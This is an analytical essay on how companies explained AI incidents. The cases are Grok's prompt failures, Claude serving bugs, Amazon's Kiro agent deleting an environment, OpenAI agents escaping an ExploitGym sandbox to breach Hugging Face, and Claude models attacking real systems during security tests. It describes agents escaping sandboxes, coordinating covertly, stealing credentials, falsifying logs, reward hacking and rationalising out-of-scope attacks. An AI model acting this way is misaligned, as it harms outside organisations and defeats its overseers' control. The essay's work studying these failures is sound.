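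One employee's bad judgement might explain either incident alone, but the two together suggest weak controls, because xAI twice let a prompt change reach the public without effective review. The February account was easier to check than the May one, since users had found the offending line themselves.

In a worse failure in July, Grok spent about 16 hours praising Hitler, calling itself "MechaHitler" and repeating antisemitic conspiracy theories. 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler* reported that nobody at xAI could explain the behavior at the time. xAI later traced it to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July that had restored discarded instructions.

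In the statement reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said it found the responsible instructions through "ablations", experiments that remove parts of a system to see what changes. It identified three: not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and language of the post Grok was answering, and to write engaging replies that sounded human. The second in particular would encourage Grok to join in on a hateful thread.

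xAI gave much better evidence here than in May, because it named the lines and the method. But it didn't publish how often Grok produced such posts with and without each line, so outsiders can't tell whether the three lines explain nearly all of the behaviour or only some of it.

In August Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, went further in a letter to members of Congress, which Jewish Insider obtained. She called the failure "a bug, plain and simple" and wrote that the posts "stemmed not from the underlying Grok language model itself". She also wrote that xAI hadn't altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning.

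Even if Lim is right that the model didn't change, it could still have contributed to the harm. A person could follow all three instructions without praising Hitler. If other models stayed civil when given the same instructions and threads, Grok's training would be part of the cause. The lawmakers raised this possibility in July, when they asked why observers shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected the model's training data and weights. Lim's answer explains why Grok's behaviour changed on 8 July, but not why this model responded to those instructions as it did.

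Musk's own explanations varied. On 9 July he described Grok as "too compliant to user prompts", and the next day he blamed a "system prompt regression", meaning that a change had made the prompt worse. *Bacon joins probe into Musk and Grok AI over allegations of antisemitism* (Wendling, 2025) also quotes a 12 July post in which Musk wrote that his team had spent hours on the system prompt but that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". If he was referring to the antisemitic posts, he contradicted the letter Lim sent the following month, though he may have meant another fault.

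Outsiders had other theories. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to a line that xAI had added to the public prompt over the 4 July weekend, telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. xAI later blamed three different lines, which apparently entered through code that the public file didn't show. Publishing the prompt, xAI's main remedy in May, therefore gave outsiders a plausible explanation but may not have let them see the lines xAI blamed.

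The computer scientist Talia Ringer instead suspected the model, suggesting in Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* that xAI had quietly begun using a new version of Grok. Only xAI's server records could rule that out. Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, asked in the Washington Post (2025) whether mass prodding by users or flawed instructions had caused the posts. According to xAI, both contributed, because the instructions made Grok amplify whatever users had already written.

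Within days xAI disclosed more faults, this time in its new model, Grok 4. According to xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), Grok 4 had no surname, so when asked for one it searched the web and found jokes about "MechaHitler". When asked for an opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said. xAI described the model's reasoning as part of the problem but made the repair in the prompt. It posted the new prompt on GitHub, so anyone could read it and try the same questions again.

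xAI had a strong interest in clearing the model. Days after the antisemitic posts, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company to use a version of Grok. A fault in the X bot's instructions would stay on X, while a fault in the model could follow it into government systems. Lim's letter stressed that other services using the model were unaffected.

### Serving infrastructure: three bugs in Claude

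In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers, and some suspected the company of degrading the models on purpose. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributed the reported problems to "infrastructure bugs alone" and denied that Anthropic ever lowers quality because of demand or server load.

A language model produces a probability for each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Other software picks a token using those probabilities and routes each request to a server. Faults in this surrounding software can make the answers worse even if the trained network hasn't changed.

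| Fault | What happened | Models and dates in 2025 | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; fixes began on 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first; 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August |
| Corrupted output | Tokens that should be rare became likely, such as Thai characters in English answers | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September | Not published |
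| Token selection | The software sometimes discarded the most probable token | Haiku 3.5, from late August to early September; possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | Not published |

The routing error looks small or large depending on whether one counts requests or users. On 9 September Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on its public status page, reported that the problem affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The postmortem added that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Both can be true because people send many messages. If each message independently had a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 45 would have about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. In practice the errors clustered, because follow-up messages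 tended to go to the same server as the first.

Three kinds of evidence distinguish these faults from a change in the model. The corrupted output and the token-selection fault didn't affect Claude on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. A change to the trained network would probably have shown up wherever customers used Claude. The problems also began when Anthropic changed particular pieces of server software, and Anthropic reported that they stopped once it had fixed or reversed those changes.

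The best evidence concerns token selection. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its software for TPUs, Google's AI chips, sometimes dropped the most probable token. Two steps of the calculation used different numerical precision, so they could identify different tokens as the most probable. Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when it fixed the precision problem. The workaround had been hiding a second fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain models and when the chips processed certain numbers of requests together.

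Anthropic reproduced this fault in a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors, and sent the program to the engineers responsible for the compiler that translates code for TPUs. The program didn't use Claude, so the trained network can't have caused the fault. Anthropic then switched to an exact method for finding the most likely tokens.

This evidence doesn't justify the word "alone". Finding three bugs doesn't rule out a fourth, and Anthropic had trouble matching complaints to causes. Its tests hadn't captured the decline that users described, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). Anthropic couldn't reproduce the token-selection fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. It also didn't explain why short requests did worse on servers built for long ones.

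Outsiders could read the published code but couldn't check the percentages. The software engineer Mike Hearn, who read the code, commented in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) that the test for the compiler bug only printed its results instead of checking them automatically.

This explanation is probably right, though Anthropic had good reason to prefer it, since customers forgive bugs more readily than a secret cut in quality. The account gives dates, affected models and code, and it includes an embarrassing admission that Anthropic's tests had missed faults lasting up to a month.

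Anthropic gave a different explanation for a second round of complaints in spring 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in Claude Code and related products, and reported that the API for outside software was unaffected. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. From 26 March a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April a new line in the system prompt limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. When Anthropic removed prompt lines one at a time, one test showed that the new line had cut performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

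Willison (2026) concluded in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the models were not to blame. That is right if "the model" means the trained network. But Anthropic made the March reduction in reasoning deliberately, after its tests had shown that it would shorten waits but make results slightly worse. Anthropic had explained the change in a notice inside the product.

A company that defines "the model" narrowly can defend its most valuable asset without writing anything false. Anthropic's assurance that "we never intentionally degrade our models" can therefore be true even when deliberate changes make the product that people call Claude worse. The Decoder connected such changes to an industry-wide shortage of computing power, while Anthropic attributed them to long delays and users' usage limits.

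### User error: Amazon and Kiro

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused an interruption the previous December at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, unnamed Amazon employees told the newspaper that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. The interruption took down one service in parts of mainland China for 13 hours. Kiro normally needs approval from two people, but it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected.

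Amazon answered that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption had affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and no customers had contacted the company about it. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Briefly's summary of the report, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, quoted the company calling AI's involvement a "coincidence".

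In both versions, the permissions were too wide, and Amazon did not deny in its reply that Kiro deleted the environment. The versions conflict over a second incident. According to GeekWire, the newspaper reported at least two outages caused by Amazon's AI tools, but Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

The deletion can be both "user error" and "AI error." If the employees' account is right, narrower permissions would have prevented it, and so would a less drastic repair by the agent. The broad permissions and the agent's choice of repair both contributed, just as the exposed token and the agent's use of it both contributed to the PocketOS incident.

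Amazon's argument about other tools shows that the permissions made the deletion possible. Whether AI's involvement was a coincidence depends on whether an agent with those permissions is more likely than an engineer to delete a live environment, and Amazon published no comparison of the two. Suppose Kiro did so in one of every 100 similar repairs and engineers in one of every 10,000. The permissions would be equally wrong in both cases, but using Kiro would make the accident a hundred times as likely.

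Some facts could still make one label fit much better than the other. If an engineer had told Kiro to delete the environment, or had approved the deletion when asked, user error would explain most of what happened. Particle's *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage* reports Amazon's position that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but Amazon didn't say in its reply whether Kiro did so in December. If Kiro had instead bypassed properly set permissions, the agent would deserve most of the blame.

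Outsiders could check very little of this. Amazon didn't publish the instruction given to Kiro, the log of its actions or the permissions involved, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. Amazon now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems, but that doesn't show which explanation is right, because the review would guard against mistakes by either people or agents.

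The "user" was Amazon's own engineer, and Amazon also built Kiro and ran the infrastructure, so the company was responsible for the interruption under either explanation. The choice of explanation matters more for sales, because a business that reads "user error" may tighten its permissions and keep using Kiro, while one that reads "AI error" may stop using it.

Amazon used similar reasoning three weeks later. On 11 March it published another correction, this time about outages on its shopping site, according to Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*. Amazon denied that AI-written code had caused any of the outages and pointed out that the newspaper had already corrected some of its own claims. One incident had involved an AI tool, but Amazon said the cause was "unrelated to AI".

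Amazon's own description undermines that conclusion. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that the AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the mistake spread further than it should have. The engineer could have checked the advice, and somebody could have updated the wiki, but the advice still made the mistake more likely. Amazon had good grounds to deny that AI-written code was responsible, but not to rule out AI as a contributing cause.

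## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI had trained the models, chosen the scaffold, set the tasks and run the servers the agents escaped from, so people afterwards argued mostly about which part of OpenAI's work had failed.

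The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each task names a flaw in a program, and the agent has to use it to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could reach a shared server that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI, they misused that server to exchange messages and, from 8 July, to reach the internet. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and used them, along with weaknesses in the company's own systems, to break in. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, read some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

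### From an unknown attacker to OpenAI

Hugging Face went public first, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion driven "end to end" by an autonomous AI agent system, but the company didn't know whose system it was. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that the company hadn't determined which model powered the agents, or whether "the attackers" had used a hosted model or one that anyone can download and run. That wording implied that somebody had launched the attack on purpose and picked a model for it. Hugging Face could see what the agents had done on its servers, but not whether anyone had told them to do it.

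The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about odd activity on OpenAI's research servers led its staff to ExploitGym, but they did not yet see a link to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another online service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

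This is unusually good evidence of who operated the agents. Two companies with separate records found the same credentials, server name and account, and one of them had a strong reason to want a different answer. But the evidence doesn't explain why the agents attacked.

The press attributed a motive to the agents almost immediately. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported on 22 July that they had intended to steal the answers to the test, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* gave the same motive the following week. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on 23 July that the company was still investigating. The next day, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

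Two fuller accounts came out on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). For the second, the researchers examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Comparing the two accounts, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stressed that OpenAI didn't learn of the breach until a week after it happened. The alert that set off its investigation came from a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, without which OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

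### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI described the incident as misaligned behaviour in "an outlier scenario", meaning that the models did things it didn't want in circumstances that rarely occur together. OpenAI's evidence points to four main causes.

The earliest of these was training. When OpenAI's staff reviewed old reinforcement learning runs, they found agents that had scored well by cheating. One had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It got into the place where OpenAI kept the original, copied the answer and received the reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no setting for that. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and also received a reward.

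OpenAI then searched the models' chains of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts, and found that cheating had become more common over the training runs behind the incident. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure also became more common in one of those runs. In the run OpenAI checked for unauthorised messages between agents, the messages stayed about as common overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

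This is better evidence than OpenAI gave for its explanation of why GPT-4o flattered users, because it includes rewarded examples and a trend. It still doesn't show how much the rewards mattered, because a model that becomes more capable during training also gets better at finding ways to cheat. OpenAI didn't report retraining the model without the faulty rewards. The admission is credible, though, because it went against OpenAI's interests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company over the incident that same week.

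The test was the second cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever answered correctly. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board came from those 198. On average, each unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as each of the others.

A task that no model has solved may still be possible. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw. That would be between 269 and 359 tasks, but only 198 tasks have never been solved by any model. Either the estimate is too high or models have produced correct answers to at least 71 tasks that can't be solved as intended, presumably by some other route.

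Hard tasks also keep agents working for longer, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason more were more likely to join the message board. The 93% figure therefore doesn't show how much of the effect came from hopeless tasks and how much from extra time. OpenAI could test this by removing the 198 tasks and giving agents the same amount of reasoning on the rest, but it reported no such run. An impossible task also explains only why an agent would look for another way to pass, not why it did that instead of reporting that it was stuck.

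Third, OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards its products usually have: filters that block dangerous hacking requests, system prompts that instruct the model to stay within bounds, and an "auto-review" mode in which a second model checks risky tool calls. Leaving out the filters was sensible, because they would have ruined a test of hacking ability. When OpenAI later ran auto-review on a sample of the recorded runs, the reviewing model flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI also believes that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

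An alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and the fourth cause was that OpenAI's staff had repeatedly failed to do so:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they had no permission to.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.
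- On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the server. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, closed the routes it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.
- At six minutes past midnight on 8 July, Greenwich time, an agent reached the internet again.

The leaders in charge of incident response didn't know about the message board when the tests resumed. OpenAI concluded that some of these early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which understates the problem. Its monitoring tool had worked in June, but the people who looked at the result let the agents carry on. If they had stopped the tests until they understood what the agents were doing, the July intrusion would probably not have happened. OpenAI failed as the operator, regardless of any faults in its models.

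Other organisations contributed too. Another company made the package server, which had flaws that nobody had known about, and Hugging Face's systems also had weaknesses. Fixing any of these might have stopped the attack or made it smaller. But these companies had no reason to expect hundreds of OpenAI's agents to attack at once, while OpenAI had been receiving warnings for six weeks.

### The hundredfold result

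After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure while it works on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this propensity "can drop over 100x" when the model runs in the ChatGPT scaffold with the system prompt that ordinary users get. In what OpenAI called preliminary experiments with Codex, the production scaffold and prompt could similarly reduce the propensity to less than 1% of what it was with the simpler, generic prompts that OpenAI uses for testing research models.

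This is a substitution test, and it is the most direct evidence in the case about what made a difference. If the result holds, OpenAI could have prevented about 99% of this behaviour by changing the setup without changing the model. The result is also reassuring for customers, who use the production setup rather than the bare one.

But OpenAI changed the scaffold and the system prompt together, and didn't report testing them separately. If the prompt made the difference, the model will respect other people's systems when told to but often won't otherwise, and anyone who writes a different prompt may lose the protection. If the scaffold's restrictions made the difference, the model may still be trying to break into those systems and failing, in which case a gap in the restrictions would let it in. Running the production scaffold with the bare prompt, and the bare scaffold with the production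 prompt, would help show which it was.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had been told to use only the intended flaw and warned that they would fail if they used another approach. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." If the prompt explains the hundredfold drop, it must do more than tell the model what its task allows, because at least some of the agents already knew that. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI hadn't published the prompt, so outsiders can't compare the two sets of instructions.

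It's also unclear which model OpenAI tested. An experimental model OpenAI never meant to release did most of the attacking, with some help from the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI stopped running the experimental model on 25 July, and told Wijk and colleagues that even its own researchers couldn't use it. Unless OpenAI ran the new test in the few days before the shutdown, the hundredfold figure is probably for a different model.

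A ratio is also little help in estimating how many incidents would remain. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. The invented figures below show how many incidents would remain in 20,000 runs after a hundredfold reduction, if each agent acted independently.

| Invented rate in the bare setup | Rate after a hundredfold cut | Expected number of agents that attack | Chance that at least one does |
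|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 100 | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 2 | 86% |
| 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.02 | 2% |

The real agents didn't act independently. One agent found working credentials and posted them on the message board, and within a day or so hundreds of others were attacking Hugging Face. When a single success can spread like this, the chance that at least one agent breaks out matters more than the average rate, and cutting the average rate a hundredfold might not lower that chance much.

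Even if changing the scaffold reliably changed the attack rate a hundredfold, the model could still have a serious fault, as with the invented storage-cleaning agents. To judge the model, OpenAI would have to put a different one in the same bare setup and see whether it attacked less often.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the experimental model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. That could mean the experimental model was far more inclined to attack, which would fit OpenAI's description of it as trained to be highly persistent. It could also mean that OpenAI launched 19 times as many runs of the experimental model, in which case the two models were equally inclined to attack.

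### What the outside investigators found

METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI on 29 July to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether ExploitGym had contributed. METR had already proposed questions like the first six for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records.

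They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 of those had joined the attack. Between 8 and 13 July the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents gave assignments to others, and one coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. OpenAI had started these agents in separate sandboxes and intended them to work alone.

The investigators also disputed the motive reported in the press. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, so most of them had little need to steal answers. Their chains of thought show that they had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that an automated scorer would check *how* they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

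OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they had generated and received full marks. The main reason for the attack was therefore the agents' false belief about the scoring. OpenAI could have corrected that belief in a sentence, but telling agents that nobody checks for cheating would have created a different problem.

The first reports did have some basis, however. Wijk and colleagues used a model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. On the day they published, OpenAI was still explaining the attack as an attempt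 to find or steal solutions. Both motives were present, and the evidence suggests the scorer was the more common one.

These motives come from text that the models wrote before acting, so the investigators could check whether the next actions fitted the reasoning. That makes them better evidence than an explanation produced afterwards, such as the "confession" in the PocketOS case. The written reasons may still not be what determined the models' actions.

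Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. Wijk and colleagues describe one that declined outright after reasoning that another agent's activity was malicious and that it should stay away. A second agent avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because that would pose "huge ethical risks", but it kept using stolen credentials. Many noted that the attack was outside their task and went ahead. One said, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that alerted a human, though between three and six considered it.

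The refusal shows that the setup didn't force agents to take part. But Wijk and colleagues don't say which model the refusing agent ran on, and one refusal among hundreds of agents is much weaker evidence about the models than the 90% figure.

Not every agent arrived at the attack on its own. About a quarter of the 100 agents in the sample gave an assignment from another agent, or a division of labour, as one of their reasons. An OpenAI researcher suggested that the models might have treated such messages as instructions because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate. If so, other agents were in effect acting as operators, though no human had appointed them. A test that runs one agent at a time would miss this cause.

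### What they could not examine

The terms stopped the investigators from examining most of OpenAI's causal claims. They could not investigate how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI had responded. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI set 26 June as the earliest date in scope, a month after the first warnings. The breach of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July was also out of scope. Their work supports OpenAI's claim about impossible tasks, but only OpenAI's own statements support its accounts of the training, the missed warnings and the hundredfold result.

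The investigators also had little time, because OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 records of individual agents, and most of the agents that wrote a sample of messages were missing from them. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the records covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,300 records in all, which let them trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had posted them. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the visit, but under its original plan the report would have relied on less than a third of the evidence.

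The records were far too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Some of the logs were also unreliable because the agents had falsified a few entries.

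OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the chains of thought, so the investigators paraphrased others, and it removed some details of how the experimental model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings, and I see no sign that this concern changed those findings, but readers can't check what OpenAI took out.

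### A failure of engineering or of alignment

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar argues that the incident was more a systems problem than an alignment problem (a failure to make a model's behaviour match what people intend). He would examine the harness closely before blaming alignment, because he sees a model as a brain in a vat, which can do nothing until a harness gives it tools. Most other commentary was about agents going "rogue". OpenAI had chosen a permissive harness and prompt, and had let agents alter records of their own actions. Haldar thinks that ordinary monitoring of network traffic should have exposed the agents much sooner.

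There are good reasons for Haldar's view. Security engineers don't normally rely on the good behaviour of whatever they put in a sandbox, least of all when testing how well it can hack. The great majority of the messages between the agents passed through a server that OpenAI controlled, and the agents first reached the internet in July through the same server. OpenAI could have isolated the agents from one another, or shut the tests down in June, without first solving the much harder problem of training a model that never cheats. The hundredfold result also gives Haldar's view some limited support.

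He is less convincing on monitoring. OpenAI's tools did detect the agents, on 27 June and again on 5 July, and the staff who investigated the June alert identified the message board. More alerts would not have helped much if the staff had responded to them in the same way. This was still a systems failure, but the system included people and their procedures as well as software.

The case for an alignment failure starts with how the agents responded to obstacles. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, but within two days agents had found another and rebuilt their message board by a new method. When agents pursue a goal this flexibly, each repair does less to stop them. Many of the agents had also noted that the attack was outside their task, so better information about the rules would not have been enough to prevent it.

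The behaviour wasn't confined to one model or one test either. Agents had begun leaving each other messages during training in May. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July attack. On 19 July, agents running a third model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain control of the package server. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta had since disclosed that their own models hacked real systems during testing. Broken tasks, software flaws and tired on-call staff are normal in any large organisation. A model that is safe only when these don't coincide isn't safe, and OpenAI's "outlier scenario" will recur in some other form.

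The two arguments are compatible. The engineering failures best explain how the agents got as far as Hugging Face, and the training best explains why so many of them tried. OpenAI plans to address both by making isolation and monitoring stricter and by changing its training.

The two sides disagree about what to take as given and what to change. An engineer assumes that the model may try anything, and asks why the security had a gap. Someone worried about alignment assumes that there will always be a gap somewhere, and asks why the model was looking for one.

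The underlying disagreement is about the future, and evidence could settle some of it. If a good scaffold keeps cutting attacks a hundredfold as models become more capable, Haldar's priorities are right. If the reduction shrinks from one model to the next, containment is becoming less effective, and developers will have to rely more on how they train the models. OpenAI could use the test it already has to run each new model in both the bare and the production setup, and publish the actual attack rates as well as the ratio between them.

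## Anthropic's revised account of its test incidents

When OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests for anything similar. It found that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. On 30 July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On 9 September it withdrew the main argument for that view and called the models' conduct misaligned.

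### Four incidents and one open connection

The two accounts agree on the set-up. Claude was doing capture-the-flag exercises, with a hidden flag to retrieve as in ExploitGym. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), an outside partner, Irregular, provided the test environments. The prompts set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. They also stated that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had also switched off the filters and monitoring that surround its released models, to measure what the tested models could do. The tested models still had their usual safety training.

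Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 runs in July and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a fourth in a batch that its search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). That count excludes a British test in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access.

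| Model | What came before the attack | What the model did to real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A document in the exercise told staff to install a software package that didn't exist | Published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used one security firm's leaked credentials to enter its database |
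| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The model couldn't get the flag, then found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | Downloaded user data and, in the worst run, deleted an account |
| Internal research model | The environment shut down the target after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems, then stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model broke its own target by accident and couldn't end the task | Broke into an outsider's machine, collected credentials and read one person's data |

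In three of the four cases, the model looked elsewhere after making no progress on its intended target. Impossible tasks were also prominent in the OpenAI incident.

### The July explanation

In July, Anthropic argued that the models had attacked real systems because they thought those systems were part of the exercise. They had been told in the prompt that there was no internet access, and in their chains of thought they kept describing what they found as simulated. Anthropic called this belief "arguably" reasonable and concluded that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It was encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three it had examined, had stopped once it recognised a real company. In early coverage, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported the misunderstanding with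 the testing partner, and Fortune (2026) repeated Anthropic's conclusion the next day.

The July account already contained evidence against its conclusion. Opus 4.7 had recognised in all four runs that its target was real, and had carried on. Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", before deciding that it was in a simulation after all. Anthropic criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone and warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison, but its overall verdict largely accepted the models' stated reasoning.

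A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The September report supplied the evidence, and in it Anthropic conceded that it had been too confident about the models' beliefs when its only evidence was the models' own statements. It explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and it had published within a week of finding them. Haste explains why the analysis was incomplete, but Anthropic could have published the facts without naming a cause.

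*If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action alone doesn't prove misalignment, because the model may have had a benign reason, and that researchers who investigate further have usually found one. Anthropic's investigation instead started with a benign reason, supplied by the models, that looked worse the more closely Anthropic examined it.

### Resampling the Mythos 5 run

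If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought everything was simulated, then evidence that the internet was real should have made it attack less. Anthropic tested this by resampling:

1. Researchers choose a point in the recorded run, usually just before a harmful action.
2. They edit what the model has in front of it, for example by adding signs that a server is real.
3. They run the model from that point many times. Where a run goes on for several turns, another Claude model imitates the replies of the outside systems.
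4. A grading model records whether the harmful action happens, and the researchers compare that rate with the rate for the unedited run.

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its package, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of runs without the added evidence and about 88% with it. It went ahead with actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of runs in both cases. In one run it described the registry as either real or a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless".

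This is strong evidence against the July explanation, because the model's stated belief changed a great deal while its conduct hardly changed. It doesn't show that Mythos 5 was indifferent to whether its victims were real. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Mythos 5 seems to have taken any remaining doubt about whether the host was real as permission to continue.

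Anthropic also tried reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in 40% when three turns of its own activity came in between. In July Anthropic thought a prompt with clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. That now looks less certain for a run of nearly 1,900 actions, though an instruction given at the start may work better than one added during an attack.

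Resampling has its own limits. The model still sees the earlier part of the run, so it may simply be continuing bad behaviour that is already there. The edits and simulated replies may also look unnatural. Anthropic therefore trusts the differences between conditions more than the rate in any one condition.

### Evidence that Mythos 5 explained away

Anthropic next tested whether Mythos 5 could have identified whether it was in a simulation or on a real system. It showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the incident on its own, without the rest of the run. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled about 1% that way, described 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the rest.

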